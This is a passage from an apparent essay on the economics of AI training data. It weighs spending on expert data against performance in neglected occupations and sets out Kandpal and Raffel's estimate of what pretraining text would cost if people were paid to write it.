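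Outsiders could also track how well models perform in fields where nobody has bought much data. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each involving work that nobody has yet tested models on. Expert data matters less than Depue thinks if models improve in the neglected occupations about as quickly as in law and finance, but it matters more if their performance there falls further behind while general ability keeps rising.

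Developers that spend little on experts and still keep up may be benefiting from other developers' spending, so it would be harder to infer much from their progress. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Rising vendor revenue shows that developers consider the data worth buying, but progress might hardly slow if they all bought less.

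### The text that nobody paid for

These comparisons count only the data that developers pay for. Pretraining text looks cheap because developers mostly take it from the internet for free. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text.

They deliberately chose low figures. Their imaginary author writes 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to

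$$\frac{\$3.85}{30\times 60}\approx \$0.0021\ \text{per word}$$

or about $2.1 billion for a trillion words. For the 64 language models they studied, released between 2016 and 2024, they conclude that writing the training text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The figure is about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap. By the same method, and assuming three-quarters of a word per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would cost about $9.5 billion. That is more than all data vendors earn in a year by Depue's estimate, and over 3,000 times the $2.75 million of computing for the larger Olmo 3 model.

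Good writing costs far more than this. At these rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Developers could never expect to be charged the full estimate, however. Most authors wrote for their own reasons, and many earned money from readers or employers. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so assigning the full cost of writing it to each model counts the same work many times. And if developers had to pay by the word, they would train on fewer words.

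Kandpal and Raffel's figures show that pretraining text is cheap for developers because other people bore the cost of writing it, and that this could change. Of ten companies that had recently trained large models, eight would have had to spend more than 10 percent of their annual revenue to pay for the writing of the text at even $3.85 an hour, and three would have needed more than their entire revenue. Some publishers and platforms already sell licences to their text, and others are suing.

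A higher price for text would also change how developers curate it. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Discarding the rest cost almost nothing because the text was free, but at Kandpal and Raffel's rate it would have cost about $22 billion. A developer that had to buy its text would want to judge samples before paying, and would have good reason to spend more on people to judge them.
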